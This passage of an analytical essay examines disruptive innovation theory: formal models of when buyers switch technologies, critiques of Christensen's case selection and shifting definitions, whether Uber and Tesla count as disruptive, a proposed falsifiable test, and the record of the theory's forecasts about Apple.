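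Incumbents' protection depends on whether the new technology needs assets that are hard to obtain. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, distinguish specialized assets, which are useful mainly with a particular kind of product, from generic ones, which any firm can buy or hire. They predict that when a new technology makes incumbents' technical skills obsolete, the incumbents' performance will improve if selling the technology takes specialized assets and decline if generic ones are enough.

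Conner's rise in disk drives fits the second half of this prediction. In its first year it sold nearly all its drives to Compaq, so it did not need a large sales force or a name the public recognized. Portable computer makers could compare drives by their specifications and plug in whichever suited them. Seagate's links with resellers of desktop computers were of little use in that market.

A forecaster has to decide which assets matter before the outcome is known. Otherwise, it is easy to attribute an incumbent's survival to anything its rivals lacked. The forecaster could list what customers will need besides the new technology, then check whether an entrant could rent or buy those things. If it could, the incumbent's assets offer little protection.

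Complementary assets can also lead a firm to choose the wrong version of a new technology. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* presents a mathematical model of how firms invest, in which these assets both help protect an incumbent and influence which technical path it considers worth funding. Bucyrus-Erie's Hydrohoe, a partly cable-operated excavator built for its existing customers, may be an example.

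## Under what market conditions would disruption occur?

Economists and management researchers have built mathematical models of why customers would choose a new technology over an old one. These models turn Christensen's account into conditions that someone could, in principle, check before the outcome is known. In most of them, disruption means that a new technology takes mainstream customers from an old one. The old technology's makers may still survive by adopting the new one, and a sales network or trusted brand may help them.

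### When would a buyer accept less performance?

Ron Adner, then at the business school INSEAD, began with buyers' preferences in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). Each buyer in his model has a minimum performance requirement and has no use for a product that falls short of it. Performance above the minimum always adds value, but each improvement adds less than the one before.

For example, a hypothetical buyer values performance q at 200q/(q + 50) dollars and chooses the product with the larger surplus, which is its value minus its price. The old product costs $100 and the new one $60.

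| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at first | 100 | 40 |
| Value to the buyer | $133.3 | $88.9 |
| Surplus | $33.3 | $28.9 |
| Performance after both double | 200 | 80 |
| Value to the buyer | $160.0 | $123.1 |
| Surplus | $60.0 | $63.1 |

At first the buyer chooses the old product, because its extra performance is worth $44.4 and it costs only $40 more. After both products double in performance, the old product's extra performance is worth $36.9, so the buyer chooses the new one, although it is still less than half as good.

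The buyer therefore still values more performance when switching. That makes Adner's condition easier to meet than overshoot in the strict sense, where customers stop paying for more. It also affects how to interpret the expert survey, in which overshoot was the rarest of the four elements. An expert could have been right that customers still had a use for better products, even if they were ready to buy a cheaper one.

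A price cut of $4 on the old product reverses the result, because its surplus rises to $64. The new product's maker could then cut its price by a dollar and win the buyer back. If the firms keep cutting prices, the outcome depends on which one can go lower without selling at a loss, so a forecaster needs to know the firms' costs as well as their current prices.

The old product's maker cannot always keep a buyer by improving the product. This buyer would never pay more than $200 for any amount of performance, so at a price of $100 the buyer's surplus from the old product stays below $100. The surplus from the new product reaches $100 when its performance reaches 200. From then on, the old product's maker could keep the buyer only by cutting its price.

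Exactly how the value of performance falls matters a great deal. The next table compares three buyers who at first value the old product's extra performance equally. Both products keep doubling in performance, and the old one always costs $40 more.

| How the buyer values performance | Value of the old product's lead at first | After one doubling | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value levels off, as above | $44.4 | $36.9 | $25.4 |
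| Every doubling is worth the same | $44.4 | $44.4 | $44.4 |
| Every unit is worth the same | $44.4 | $88.9 | $177.8 |

Only the first buyer ever switches. The second also gets less from each extra unit than from the one before, but will always pay $40 more for the old product. Disruption therefore requires more than customers caring less and less about improvements. Unless the new product improves faster than the old one or becomes cheaper relative to it, the value of a given percentage lead must also shrink. Companies that run data centers, which mostly kept buying disk drives after flash arrived, may be close to the third buyer.

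### Two groups with different tastes

The buyer in this example cares about one measure of performance. Adner's full model has two groups of buyers who want different things, and two firms whose technologies each suit one of the groups. He describes the relationship between the groups in terms of preference overlap, which is how much one group values the improvements the other wants, and preference symmetry, which is whether that overlap is equal in both directions.

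In his simulations, different combinations lead to different kinds of competition:

- **Isolation** follows when overlap is low. Each firm keeps its own group, however much its product improves.
- **Convergence** follows when overlap is high and symmetric. Each firm becomes a serious competitor for the other's customers.
- **Disruption** follows when overlap is asymmetric. One firm wins the other's customers while keeping its own, and the other firm cannot do the same in return.

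Halden and Pell, the invented makers of dishwashing machines, fit the third pattern. Restaurants and food trucks both want to wash more plates per hour, but a truck also needs a machine that fits on a counter. A faster countertop machine from Pell benefits both, while a faster large machine from Halden doesn't help the trucks because it still won't fit. The two firms would be isolated if hygiene rules required restaurants to use a hotter rinse than any countertop machine could manage, and they would converge if Halden could shrink its machine.

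Drives for portable and desktop computers had the same asymmetry. A desktop maker could use a 3.5-inch drive once it held enough data, while a 5.25-inch drive was too big for a small portable whatever its capacity. A quick check for asymmetry is to ask whether each group would use the other group's product if it were free.

Adner also gives price a larger role than Christensen did. In Adner's account, mainstream buyers who already have plenty of performance accept the worse product because its total price is lower, even if they pay more per unit of performance. This condition has to hold when mainstream buyers switch, so a product could start out expensive and meet it ten years later. Sood and Tellis found that technologies that started out worse were not usually cheaper, but this is limited evidence against Adner's account because they compared prices when a technology first went on sale.

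Adner's simulations cannot show how many real markets have asymmetric preferences, because they only show what follows from a set of assumptions. They do give a reason why a new technology might stay in its niche permanently, which the standard account of an entrant moving steadily upmarket leaves out.

### Would the entrant want the mainstream market?

Even when mainstream buyers would accept the new product at some price, its makers may prefer not to offer that price. Adner and Zemsky (2005) analyse this decision in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* and show that the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, how many firms use each one, how large the customer groups are, and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. The working-paper version adds the cost of making each unit.

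Firms in their model compete with rivals using the same technology and rivals using the other one, but a simpler case with a single entrant shows why most of these factors matter. Suppose 1,000 food trucks would each pay up to $1,000 for Pell's washer, and 800 restaurants, which could buy Halden's machine instead, would each pay up to $700. Each washer costs $400 to make, and Pell has to charge everyone the same price.

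| Situation | Profit from food trucks only | Profit from selling to both |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600,000 | $540,000 |
| There are 1,200 restaurants | $600,000 | $660,000 |
| There are only 700 food trucks | $420,000 | $450,000 |
| Each washer costs $300 to make | $700,000 | $720,000 |
| Halden's machine costs $100 more | $600,000 | $720,000 |
| Pell can charge each group its own price | $600,000 | $840,000 |

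At the starting point, Pell stays out of the restaurant market because winning the restaurants would mean giving every food truck a $300 discount. Any one of the changes is enough to make Pell enter. Faster improvement would also make it enter, because it raises what restaurants will pay for the washer.

The third row shows that an entrant with a large, profitable foothold has the most to lose by cutting its price, even though it looks like the most dangerous kind. A small or crowded foothold pushes an entrant to expand beyond it. If rivals with similar washers had already driven the food-truck price down to $750, the sellers together would earn $350,000 from trucks alone and $540,000 from both groups. This agrees with Christensen's argument that competition between entrants drives them upmarket.

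Competition among the makers of the old product makes disruption less likely, because it keeps their prices low and leaves less room for a newcomer. A merger between them could therefore bring on disruption by raising the price that the new product has to beat. By the same logic, the wide margins that disk drive makers have had since their mergers make flash more attractive to data centers.

Economists often judge mergers with Cournot models, the kind Igami used for disk drives. In the usual result, a merger that does not cut costs makes society worse off and benefits the merging firms only if the market is already highly concentrated. Adner and Zemsky show that neither conclusion has to hold if a merger changes which technologies compete with each other.

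They also find that when a new technology moves from isolation in a niche to disruption, prices fall and society benefits overall, but the profits of firms using the technology may rise or fall. These firms gain mainstream customers but lose the high price they charged in the niche. One seller that pursues the restaurants can force all the others to cut their prices, so the new technology may win the market while most of its makers earn less.

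### When the incumbent can switch

The later paper *Disruptive Timing* models the incumbent's choice as well as the entrant's. The entrant pays a fixed cost to enter, and the incumbent can pay a fixed cost to switch to the new technology. Each technology improves through general progress, which benefits any firm that uses it, no matter when the firm started. A firm also improves through its own experience with a technology, and an incumbent that switches loses what it learned from using the old one.

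An incumbent may then sensibly let the entrant take market share for a while and switch to the new technology once general progress has made it good enough. An observer who looked only at the first few years would expect the incumbent to fail. Instead, the new technology replaces the old one, and the two firms share the market.

If general progress in a new technology is slow, its improvement depends more on which firms use it, because much of that improvement comes from their experience. An entrant may also do better by waiting, so the absence of one today is weak evidence that the technology is harmless to incumbents.

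A model by Gans, Marx and Hsu, which Gans describes in Digitopoly's *Do Disruptive Technologies Really Overturn Market Leadership* (2013), may explain why speech recognition start-ups with disruptive technologies were more likely to switch from competing with established firms to cooperating with them. The model predicts this switch when a technology is costly for incumbents to experiment with at first but improves quickly on the traditional measures. Faster expected improvement makes the switch more likely, and the switch lets the incumbent keep its lead. Rapid progress therefore makes the new technology more likely to reach mainstream customers, but it also gives the incumbent more reason to license the technology or buy its maker. According to *Does Technology Disruption Always Mean Industry Disruption?*, technologies that the media called disruptive often left an industry's existing order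 intact.

### Encroachment from the low end and the high end

The models so far ask whether a new product will take mainstream customers. Glen Schmidt and Cheryl Druehl, in *When Is a Disruptive Innovation Disruptive?* (2008), ask which customers it will take first. They call the process encroachment. In high-end encroachment, the most demanding customers switch first and the product then spreads downward. In low-end encroachment, it spreads upward from the least demanding. They match the high-end pattern to sustaining innovations and the low-end pattern to disruptive ones, which they divide into three types. Anderson (2008), in *Sneaky Disruption High and Low*, gives an example of each:

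| Type of low-end encroachment | Where the new product sells first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The low end of the existing market | Discount retailers against department stores |
| Fringe-market | People whose needs differ slightly from those of existing low-end customers | The iPod against CDs |
| Detached-market | People whose needs are very different | Mobile phones against landlines |

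The immediate type corresponds to Christensen's low-end foothold, and the other two divide up his new-market foothold. *A strategy for opening a new market* (Druehl and Schmidt, 2008) analyses the detached type in more detail. This type is probably the hardest for an incumbent to notice, because the product's first customers buy it for a quite different purpose.

The underlying idea is the reservation price, the most that a buyer would pay for a product. Imagine 100 possible buyers in a line, from the most demanding to the least. The first would pay $300 for the old product, and each person after that would pay $2 less. For the new product the first would pay $150, and each person after that 50 cents less. The old product costs $150, so on its own it sells to 75 people. The new one then appears and gradually gets cheaper:

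| Price of the new product | Buy the old product | Buy the new product | New product's buyers taken from the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| $105 | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| $90 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| $60 | 40 | 60 | 35 |

When the new product starts to sell, three-quarters of its customers had bought nothing before, and the old product's maker loses only its five least demanding customers. By the last row of the table, most of the new product's customers have come from the old one. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum* uses smaller disk drives to teach business students this pattern, in which the new product at first seems to pose little threat. High-end encroachment requires a new product that the most demanding buyers value especially highly, such as a faster processor.

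A forecaster should watch both ends of the market, because flash storage followed the detached pattern in cameras and the high-end pattern in the first solid-state drives for computers. *High-end Encroachment Patterns of New Products* divides the high-end pattern into immediate, new-attribute and new-market types. A forecaster who looked only for cheap and inferior products would miss all three.

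Forecasters can easily use these labels without measuring anything, but the labels add something to a forecast only if someone has estimated what customers would pay for the new and old products. Anderson found all three kinds of low-end encroachment in scholarly publishing at once, and put search engines and Wikipedia in the fringe-market type. That may be right, but Anderson gives no figures for what readers or libraries would have paid for either the new products or the old ones.

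### What a forecaster would have to measure

Taken together, the models call for a long list of measurements:

- the minimum performance that each group of buyers will accept
- what each group would pay for further improvement, at several levels of performance
- how much each group values the improvements that the other group wants
- how quickly each product is improving, and the lowest price at which its makers can sell it profitably
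- the number of firms using each technology, the size of each group of buyers, and whether firms can charge the groups different prices
- what it would cost the incumbent to switch, and how much of the new technology's progress would be available to it

Even this list covers only products that replace one another. Adner and Lieberman argue that complements, which customers use together with a firm's product, can also disrupt that firm.

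Some of these quantities are fairly easy to find, because trade publications often record prices, specifications and the number of firms. What buyers would pay is harder to find. Market researchers use a method called conjoint analysis, in which they show people invented products with different features and prices, ask which they prefer, and work out from the answers what each feature is worth. Jedidi and Zhang (2002), in *Augmenting Conjoint Analysis to Estimate Consumer Reservation Price*, extended the method to estimate what each person would pay for a whole product. They explain that a researcher at Compaq could use such estimates to predict which of Dell's customers would switch to a Compaq notebook.

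Studies of actual technological change have measured some of the conditions for disruption. Igami's model of disk drive makers estimates what buyers would pay for capacity, but his equation assumes that every doubling was worth the same, about $250, however much the drive already held. The estimate therefore cannot show whether the value of a percentage lead in capacity shrank as drives improved, as Adner's argument requires.

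Chandrasekaran and colleagues used total sales to estimate the sizes of three groups of adopters: leapfroggers, who go straight to the new technology; people whose purchases reduce sales of the old one; and dual users, who keep both. Leapfroggers can make up most of the adopters early in a new technology's life, so early sales growth may be a poor guide to how many customers the incumbent is losing, as in the encroachment example. But the groups are defined by what people did, and a forecaster would also need to know what would make dual users give up the old product.

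The speech recognition study by Gans, Marx and Hsu tests a model more directly, but they identified the disruptive technologies only after it was clear which ones had improved. None of these studies measured preference overlap and symmetry before a new technology reached the mainstream and then checked whether the prediction came true.

Such a study would have to include people who are not yet customers. To apply Adner's model in 1985, Seagate's marketers would have had to ask desktop computer makers what they would pay for a 3.5-inch drive with 40 or 80 MB, as well as asking about the 20 MB prototype. They would also have had to find out whether makers of portable computers, many of which did not exist yet, could ever use a 5.25-inch drive.

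## Can the theory be shown wrong?

A forecaster who measured all these conditions would still need to know which result would contradict the theory. Since at least 2000, critics have accused Christensen of picking examples that support his theory. They have also complained that he and his co-authors changed the meaning of disruption when a case did not fit.

### Did Christensen choose cases by their outcome?

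Suppose 100 firms enter various markets at the low end, and 10 of them topple the leading firm. A book that describes only those 10 would show a perfect record, although the true success rate is 10%. The book would also leave out the firms that attacked the leaders directly with better products, so a reader could not tell whether the low end was a good place to start:

| | Low-end entrants that topple the leader | Direct attackers that topple the leader |
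|---|---|---|
| The low end is the better route | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| The low end is the worse route | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The 10 stories in the book would be the same in both rows.

The marketing scholar Erwin Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), set out this charge in detail. It has three premises:

1. Christensen's case studies are all of disruptive technologies that succeeded.
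2. Other technologies that might have been disruptive failed.
3. Successes alone cannot show how to recognise the next success in advance.

The claim about the case studies is fair for steel and excavators but less so for disk drives, where Christensen also recorded the many entrants that failed. Christensen and colleagues reported in 2015 that only 6% of the disk drive entrants that took on established firms directly succeeded. That figure accounts for failures as well as successes, but it covers only one industry.

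Some promising technologies fail, such as Danneels's example of Iridium, a satellite phone network. Christensen and colleagues call such failures "boundary markers" for the theory, not evidence against it. These markers are useful only if they show where the theory stops applying, and Christensen and colleagues don't explain what separated the internet retailers that failed from the few that prospered. They add that the theory offers very little guidance on how to win in the foothold market.

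Michael Raynor accepts the premise about successes. He wrote for Deloitte that case studies can show that a disruptive path exists and explain why it works, but that testing a prediction about probabilities requires statistics on a whole population of firms. This is a good answer to critics who think one counterexample refutes the theory. It also means Christensen's cases are not evidence of how often disruption happens.

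According to King, Christensen wanted critics to test the theory on historical cases. If he was right, the expert survey of his 77 examples is such a test. If Raynor is right, case studies did not validate the theory in the 13 industries that Christensen and colleagues list in 2015, from motorcycles to heart surgery. Defenders who dismiss the cases that don't fit as mere theory-building cannot consistently cite the ones that do as proof.

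Danneels, citing the management scholar Jay Barney, also raises the possibility that some firms guess right about a new technology by luck, and researchers then find reasons for their success. To remedy both problems, Danneels proposed listing every technology that came out of a scientific field such as genetics and following them all for decades. Sood and Tellis's later study of 36 technologies came close to this, though it did not record who the first customers were.

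### When does an exception count against the theory?

Christensen welcomed results that did not fit his theory. A former co-author recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Anomalies of Disruption* that Christensen had a handmade sign on his office door that read "Anomalies Wanted". In his 2006 defence of the theory, he drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how science changes. An essay on his website, *Theory of Theory Building* (2012), describes testing as a way to find anomalies that lead to a better theory.

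Research on newspapers illustrates this method. Christensen and Bower had argued in 1996 that established firms withhold money from projects their customers do not want, but other research found that firms sometimes funded such projects generously. Clark Gilbert studied how newspapers responded to digital media and found that they committed more money when executives saw the new technology as a threat than when they saw it as an opportunity. Even then, other forms of inertia kept them from adopting it, according to the 2018 review by Christensen and colleagues.

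The revision improved the theory by helping to predict when incumbents would spend money, but it also made the theory harder to refute. The 1996 version already covered incumbents that refused to spend and then lost, and the revised version also covers those that spend heavily and still lose. Only an incumbent's survival could now count against the claim, and the theory can explain some survivors too.

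Hewlett-Packard led the market in laser printers and then also in inkjet printers, which Christensen regarded as disruptive. The 2018 review quotes a 2006 passage in which he and Gilbert call this an exception but not an anomaly. They define an anomaly as a result that the theory can neither predict nor explain. They compare the case to aeroplanes, which fly without disproving gravity because their wings produce lift. Hewlett-Packard succeeded, they argue, because it created an autonomous unit for inkjet printers, as the theory recommends.

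The distinction is reasonable, but the comparison with flight is too generous to the theory. An engineer can calculate before take-off whether a wing will lift a plane. To make a similar prediction about an incumbent, someone would have to specify beforehand how separate its new unit must be, and for how long. Danneels points out that Hewlett-Packard merged its inkjet unit back into the main company once the unit was large and profitable. The brokerage Charles Schwab also began online trading in a separate division and later merged it with the rest of the firm. Whether these units count as separate therefore depends on the year.

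In 2002 Christensen narrowed his advice, writing that an incumbent needs a separate organisation only if the new product requires a different cost structure or is too small to matter to the parent company. An incumbent that succeeds without one could therefore be an anomaly, or it may never have needed one. Micropolis, a disk drive maker that switched to a smaller drive without a separate unit, looks like an anomaly unless someone can show that it met neither condition.

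### Did the definition move?

The other charge is that a critic can never pin the theory down. Its premises are that Christensen set no clear test for what is disruptive, that he and his co-authors revised the definition after meeting awkward cases, and that they can therefore reclassify any counterexample. The definition did change:

| Date | Change | Effect on which cases qualify |
|---|---|---|
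| 1995–1997 | Christensen writes about disruptive *technology*, which starts out worse for mainstream customers but suits a fringe group | New technologies only |
| 2003 | Disruptive *innovation* replaces it, and a new-market foothold joins the low-end one | New business models and products for first-time buyers also qualify |
| 2006 | An innovation can be disruptive whatever its outcome | Failures qualify |
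| 2015 | A disruptive innovation must, by definition, start in one of the two footholds | Products that start with mainstream customers do not qualify |

The 2003 change made it easier to find cases that match the theory, because it added first-time buyers as a foothold, and almost any new product attracts some of them. Some revision is normal in a young theory, and the authors had a good reason for this one. They had assumed that disruption always started in the lowest tier of an existing market, and then noticed entrants selling to people who had never bought the product.

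Danneels and Gerard Tellis, who co-wrote the study of 36 technologies, accused Christensen of calling technologies disruptive only after they had won. In his 2006 article, which Raynor quotes in Deloitte, Christensen asked them to show where he had done so and promised "a letter of apology and retraction" if they could. His later view of Uber supports him. In 2015 he and his co-authors refused to call it disruptive even though it was one of the most successful start-ups in the world, which suggests they didn't simply give the label to winners.

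That does not answer the complaint that the criteria are unclear. Christensen wrote in 2000 that disruptive technologies are "typically simpler, cheaper, and more reliable and convenient". Danneels asks which of these features a technology must have and which are merely common. He notes that Amazon started in the mainstream book market, that digital cameras cost more than film cameras to buy but less to use, and that DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes. He suggests a different core definition, in which a disruptive technology changes the measures on which firms compete.

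Raynor's reply to Lepore shows that whether a case counts as disruptive can depend on the criteria used. Lepore had described subprime mortgages, which banks sold to people who previously could not borrow, as a disruptive innovation that ended in a financial crisis. Raynor answered that they were not disruptive because the new customers were not a smaller or less attractive group, the lenders had no new business model, and no improving technology drove the product forward. He may be right, but the short definition of 2015 requires only a foothold and a product that mainstream customers at first consider inferior. A reader who used that definition could have reached the opposite verdict, since lending to people who previously could not borrow sounds like a new-market foothold.

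Readers disagree even about what the theory originally said. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, says that the disk drive study described new-market disruption and that Christensen added low-end disruption later. Christensen and colleagues give the opposite order. The accounts differ partly because Thompson uses "low-end disruption" for the separate claim that modular products win once they are good enough. He accepts the new-market theory but rejects the low-end one, arguing that its examples are mostly of business buyers and that consumers also care about qualities nobody can measure.

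Two other scholars tried to solve the problem by dividing the theory. Constantinos Markides argued in 2006 that new technologies, new business models and entirely new products compete in different ways, so researchers should not treat them as one phenomenon. Joshua Gans's book *The Disruption Dilemma* (2016) separates two reasons that firms fail. In demand-side disruption, a firm concentrates on its main customers and underestimates a product aimed at a niche. In supply-side disruption, a firm has become so good at its existing way of working that it cannot develop the new skills it needs.

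Gans's division between demand-side and supply-side causes makes the theory easier to test because each would leave different evidence. If the cause is demand-side, the incumbent should be able to build a good version of the new product but see no reason to sell it. If it is supply-side, the incumbent should attempt the new product but make a poor version. In his thesis, Christensen compared the designs of new and established drive makers and found no significant difference in quality, which counts against a supply-side explanation for those firms.

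### Is Uber disruptive?

Christensen and colleagues argued in 2015 that Uber is not disruptive to taxis. They said Uber could have started at the low end only if taxis had been too plentiful, too easy to use and too clean for many customers' needs. It did not start in a new market either, because most of its first customers already hired rides. Under the theory, mainstream customers also reject a disruptive product until its quality improves, but Uber's riders did not wait for it to improve.

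They also point out that many taxi companies introduced their own hailing apps and challenged Uber's legality, as incumbents usually do when a rival goes after their best customers.

Some objections rest on a misreading of this argument. Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* says the 2015 article denied Uber the "disruptive" label because Uber did not start out by undercutting taxis, but price was not one of the article's two reasons. *Disrupting Mr. Disrupter*, a column on the same article, warns that managers who pay too much attention to the theory will miss other threats. The advice is sensible, but "not disruptive" was never meant to reassure taxi companies. The theory predicts that they will fight hard against a rival that attacks their main business.

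A better objection is that Uber is several services. It began with black cars, a kind of limousine, and added a cheaper service, UberX, in 2012. Someone who had always taken the bus because taxis cost too much might have started hiring rides when UberX arrived, which would make it a new-market product for that person. Christensen and colleagues accept that Uber probably increased total demand, but reply that it reached neglected customers only after it had won mainstream ones, which is the wrong order for disruption.

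"What Is Disruptive Innovation?" (2015) assesses UberSELECT separately from Uber's other services. UberSELECT offered more luxurious cars than Uber's standard service and cost less than a traditional limousine, but customers could not book in advance. The paper says this likely put Uber on a disruptive path in the limousine business. If critics may also assess UberX separately, the order in which Uber as a company found its customers no longer settles whether UberX is disruptive.

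The theory also lacks a threshold for how many new customers count as a foothold. Suppose a survey of UberX's first 1,000 riders in a city found that 600 would otherwise have taken a taxi and 400 would have taken a bus or driven. One reader could conclude that UberX served mainly existing taxi customers, and another that 400 new customers are plenty for a foothold. The 2015 article doesn't settle the disagreement, because it says only that Uber did not "primarily" target people who were not already customers.

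Uber's success is some evidence against a different part of the theory, which predicts that entrants with better products will usually lose to incumbents. Christensen and colleagues call Uber an outlier and explain that regulation had left taxi companies with few ways to innovate. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after Uber had succeeded. They could have used it to predict that Uber would do worse in cities where taxi companies were free to change their prices and services.

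But Uber alone cannot refute a theory about probabilities. If each entrant that attacks incumbents directly has a 6% chance of success and 50 of them try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Critics who name only Uber, Tesla and the iPhone are also choosing cases by their outcome.

### Is Tesla disruptive?

Fortune (2015) reported that the theory also excludes Tesla, but the reason is different. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, was an electric sports car that cost around $100,000. Its buyers were wealthy and nearly all must have owned cars already, so it had neither a low-end nor a new-market foothold. Tesla then moved down to cheaper models, whereas disruptive entrants are supposed to move up. In their 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues say that "high-end" disruption is incompatible with several of the theory's important premises, though they allow that a new theory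 could explain it.

The same criteria give the following results for both firms:

| Criterion | Uber against taxis | Tesla against petrol cars |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with overserved, low-end customers | No | No |
| Starts with people who did not buy the product before | Mostly no for the company, arguable for UberX | No |
| Mainstream customers at first consider it worse | Mostly no | Depends on the measure |
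| Incumbents have little reason to respond | No, taxi companies fought back | Disputed |
| Improves and moves upmarket | No, it started in the mainstream | No, it moved down in price |

Two careful readers would probably agree on whether each firm had a low-end foothold. They could differ over Tesla's quality, because the Roadster accelerated faster than most petrol cars but took hours to recharge. Danneels anticipated this difficulty in 2004, when he used cars as an example of a product with too many important measures for a simple chart, including acceleration, range, convenience of fuelling, towing capacity and noise.

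Two readers could also disagree about what motivated the established carmakers. One might point out that the firms had strong reasons to defend their luxury customers, and the other that selling electric cars would make their engine factories less valuable. Danneels wrote in 2004 that established carmakers were leading the development of cars that did not run on fossil fuels, so lack of ability seems an unlikely reason for a slow response.

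Whether an innovation counts as disruptive can depend on the definition. In *Is Uber disruptive?*, Gans gives two criteria. The innovation must at first perform worse on qualities that incumbents' customers care about, and it must be improving fast enough to compete for those customers eventually. He does not mention price or who buys first there. An electric car with too little range for most drivers and a battery that improves every year could meet both criteria. Under the 2015 definition, the same car is not disruptive because its first buyers were not the kind that definition requires.

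### A version that could fail

Raynor's statement of the theory in Deloitte is the easiest to test. He predicts that entrants on a disruptive path are more likely to succeed than entrants on a sustaining one. He also claims that trained people can identify a disruptive path without knowing how the business turned out. To check both claims, researchers would have to write down the following facts while the outcome was still unknown:

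- the market, its leading firms and their shares of sales
- what the entrant's first customers used before, and what share of them must be new or overserved for a foothold to count
- how the incumbents' customers rate the new product, on measures chosen in advance
- how quickly the product is improving, and which technology makes this possible
- how much each incumbent is spending on a response, and whether a separate unit controls the money
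- what counts as success for the entrant and as defeat for the incumbent, and by what date

Two people should then classify every entrant separately from the same file. If they often disagreed, the definition would need more work before anyone could test the theory. Otherwise, the researchers could follow the sustaining and disruptive groups until the deadline. Suppose each group had 100 entrants and 6 in the sustaining group succeeded. Twenty successes in the disruptive group would strongly support Raynor, while six or fewer would count against him. Nine would be inconclusive, because a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Detecting a small advantage would therefore require many more firms.

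A study's end date matters as much as the classification. In 2004, Danneels named Kodak as an established company that had succeeded in digital cameras. Kodak once had 28% of the North American digital camera market, according to King, but later went bankrupt. A study would have counted it as a surviving incumbent if it ended in 2004 but as a failure if it ended in 2014.

Raynor's prediction is about entrants, so a favourable result would not show that incumbents lose. Christensen and colleagues say in their 2018 review that the theory is more concerned with firms losing industry leadership than with firms closing down. A test of the claim that disruption causes leaders to lose their position would compare leading firms that faced a disruptive entrant with similar firms that did not. If both groups lost their lead equally often, the claim would fail even if many entrants had grown rich. If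 the leaders that lost their position had responded early with plenty of money, that would contradict Christensen's explanation of why leaders lose it.

The review also lists four questions as unanswered: when disruption is most and least likely, how fast it happens, which responses work best for incumbents, and how a firm's choice of financial measures affects what it invests in. For example, a steelmaker that tracks its profit margin as a percentage has a reason to drop cheap products, while one that tracks dollars of profit per ton might keep them.

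The country where companies compete may be one of the missing conditions. Henry Chesbrough, whose research Danneels describes, found that as disk drives changed, established makers lost their lead in the United States but kept it in Japan. He pointed to differences in how easily engineers changed jobs, how much venture capital start-ups could raise, how loyal customers were to their suppliers, and what governments subsidised. A forecast based only on the product and its customers would have been the same in both countries.

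Hotels show why researchers have to state such conditions before the outcome is known. Cheap chains rarely moved up to challenge luxury ones, and Raynor argues that this is because a better concierge costs a cheap hotel as much as an expensive one. He argues that disruption needs an "extendable core", a technology or business model that lets an entrant improve without taking on the incumbent's costs. The 2018 review suggests that Airbnb's online marketplace and guest ratings may have given the hotel industry one. If researchers identify an extendable core only after an entrant has moved upmarket, no industry can contradict the idea. To test it, they would have to name the industries that have an extendable core now. If entrants then moved upmarket just as often in other industries, that would count against the theory.

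## How have predictions made with the theory turned out?

Christensen and his co-authors never ran a trial like the one above, but they made public forecasts for more than two decades. The summary of Christensen and colleagues' 2015 article called the theory "a powerful tool for predicting which industry entrants will succeed". King replies that Christensen and his colleagues never tested that power with numbers, apart from one study at Intel. The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual forecasts, many without a deadline.

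### Apple's music players and phones

In January 2006 an interviewer asked Christensen whether Apple could keep up its success with the iPod music player. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* quotes his answer, "I don't think so." He was applying the companion claim about product design, and expected modular players to beat Apple's integrated iPod once they were good enough.

In June 2007, the month the iPhone went on sale, Christensen made three forecasts in another interview. He expected mobile phones to disrupt the iPod, because phones kept getting better and some people would accept a clunkier player with less storage. *Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail* (Jeremy, 2007) quoted this forecast before the launch. *Interview with Clayton Christensen* (Schnell, 2007) recorded his view that Google had "a pretty good run ahead of them". He also said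 of the iPhone that "the probability of success is going to be limited". He reasoned that it was a better phone aimed at Nokia's own customers, so Nokia had every reason to fight back and would probably win.

Christensen was right about Google, which still led internet search nearly two decades later. He was also right that phones would replace the iPod, which Apple stopped making in 2022, although many iPod customers moved to the iPhone. He was badly wrong about the iPhone. Digitopoly's *Why the iPhone confounds disruption theorists* (2015) lists Nokia, Motorola, Sony Ericsson and BlackBerry as leading phone makers that lost their position after the iPhone appeared.

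Christensen explained the mistake in a 2014 interview, reproduced in *Christensen responds to New Yorker* (2014). He had compared the iPhone with Nokia's phones and missed that it "was competing against the laptop disruptively". This is partly right, since people now do many things on a phone that once required a computer. But it explains only why the iPhone hurt computer makers. It doesn't explain why Nokia lost despite having the motive to respond, which is the part of the forecast that failed. Raynor, writing for Deloitte in the same year, did not adopt the new account and called the iPhone a sustaining product that happened to succeed. A forecaster using the theory in 2007 would have needed to know which incumbent to compare the iPhone with, and the theory's two best-known advocates still disagreed about that in 2014.

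In May 2012 Christensen returned to the companion claim, worrying that "modularity will do its work on Apple". Many manufacturers made phones running Google's Android software, and these phones were spreading faster than the iPhone. Two years later he told a magazine that Android was "killing Apple", according to Poynter (2014), and summed up his record on the company as "So I got it wrong; then I got it right."

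Android phones outsell iPhones by a wide margin. But Apple still designs the iPhone as an integrated product in 2026, and has become one of the most valuable companies in the world. In the Stratechery essay, written when the iPhone 5C was new, Ben Thompson predicted that iPhone sales would not collapse. He argued that a phone can never be too pleasant to use, so the iPhone would not overshoot its buyers' needs. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, counted three wrong predictions about Apple, made in 2006, 2007 and 2012. Those from 2006 and 2012 matter most for predicting whether integrated or modular products will win, because Christensen used the companion claim to make both, and both times he overestimated how much modular products would win and how soon.

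### Money and strategy based on the theory

Critics often cite the Disruptive Growth Fund, a mutual fund that opened in March 2000 to invest in disruptive companies. Swedroe, an investment researcher, writes that it lost 64% of its value and closed within a year, but Raynor says it closed in 2002. Swedroe also says Christensen picked the shares. Christensen said in the 2014 interview that the rules of his university and the financial regulator forbade him from doing so, and that Neil Eisner, a St. Louis broker, ran the fund.

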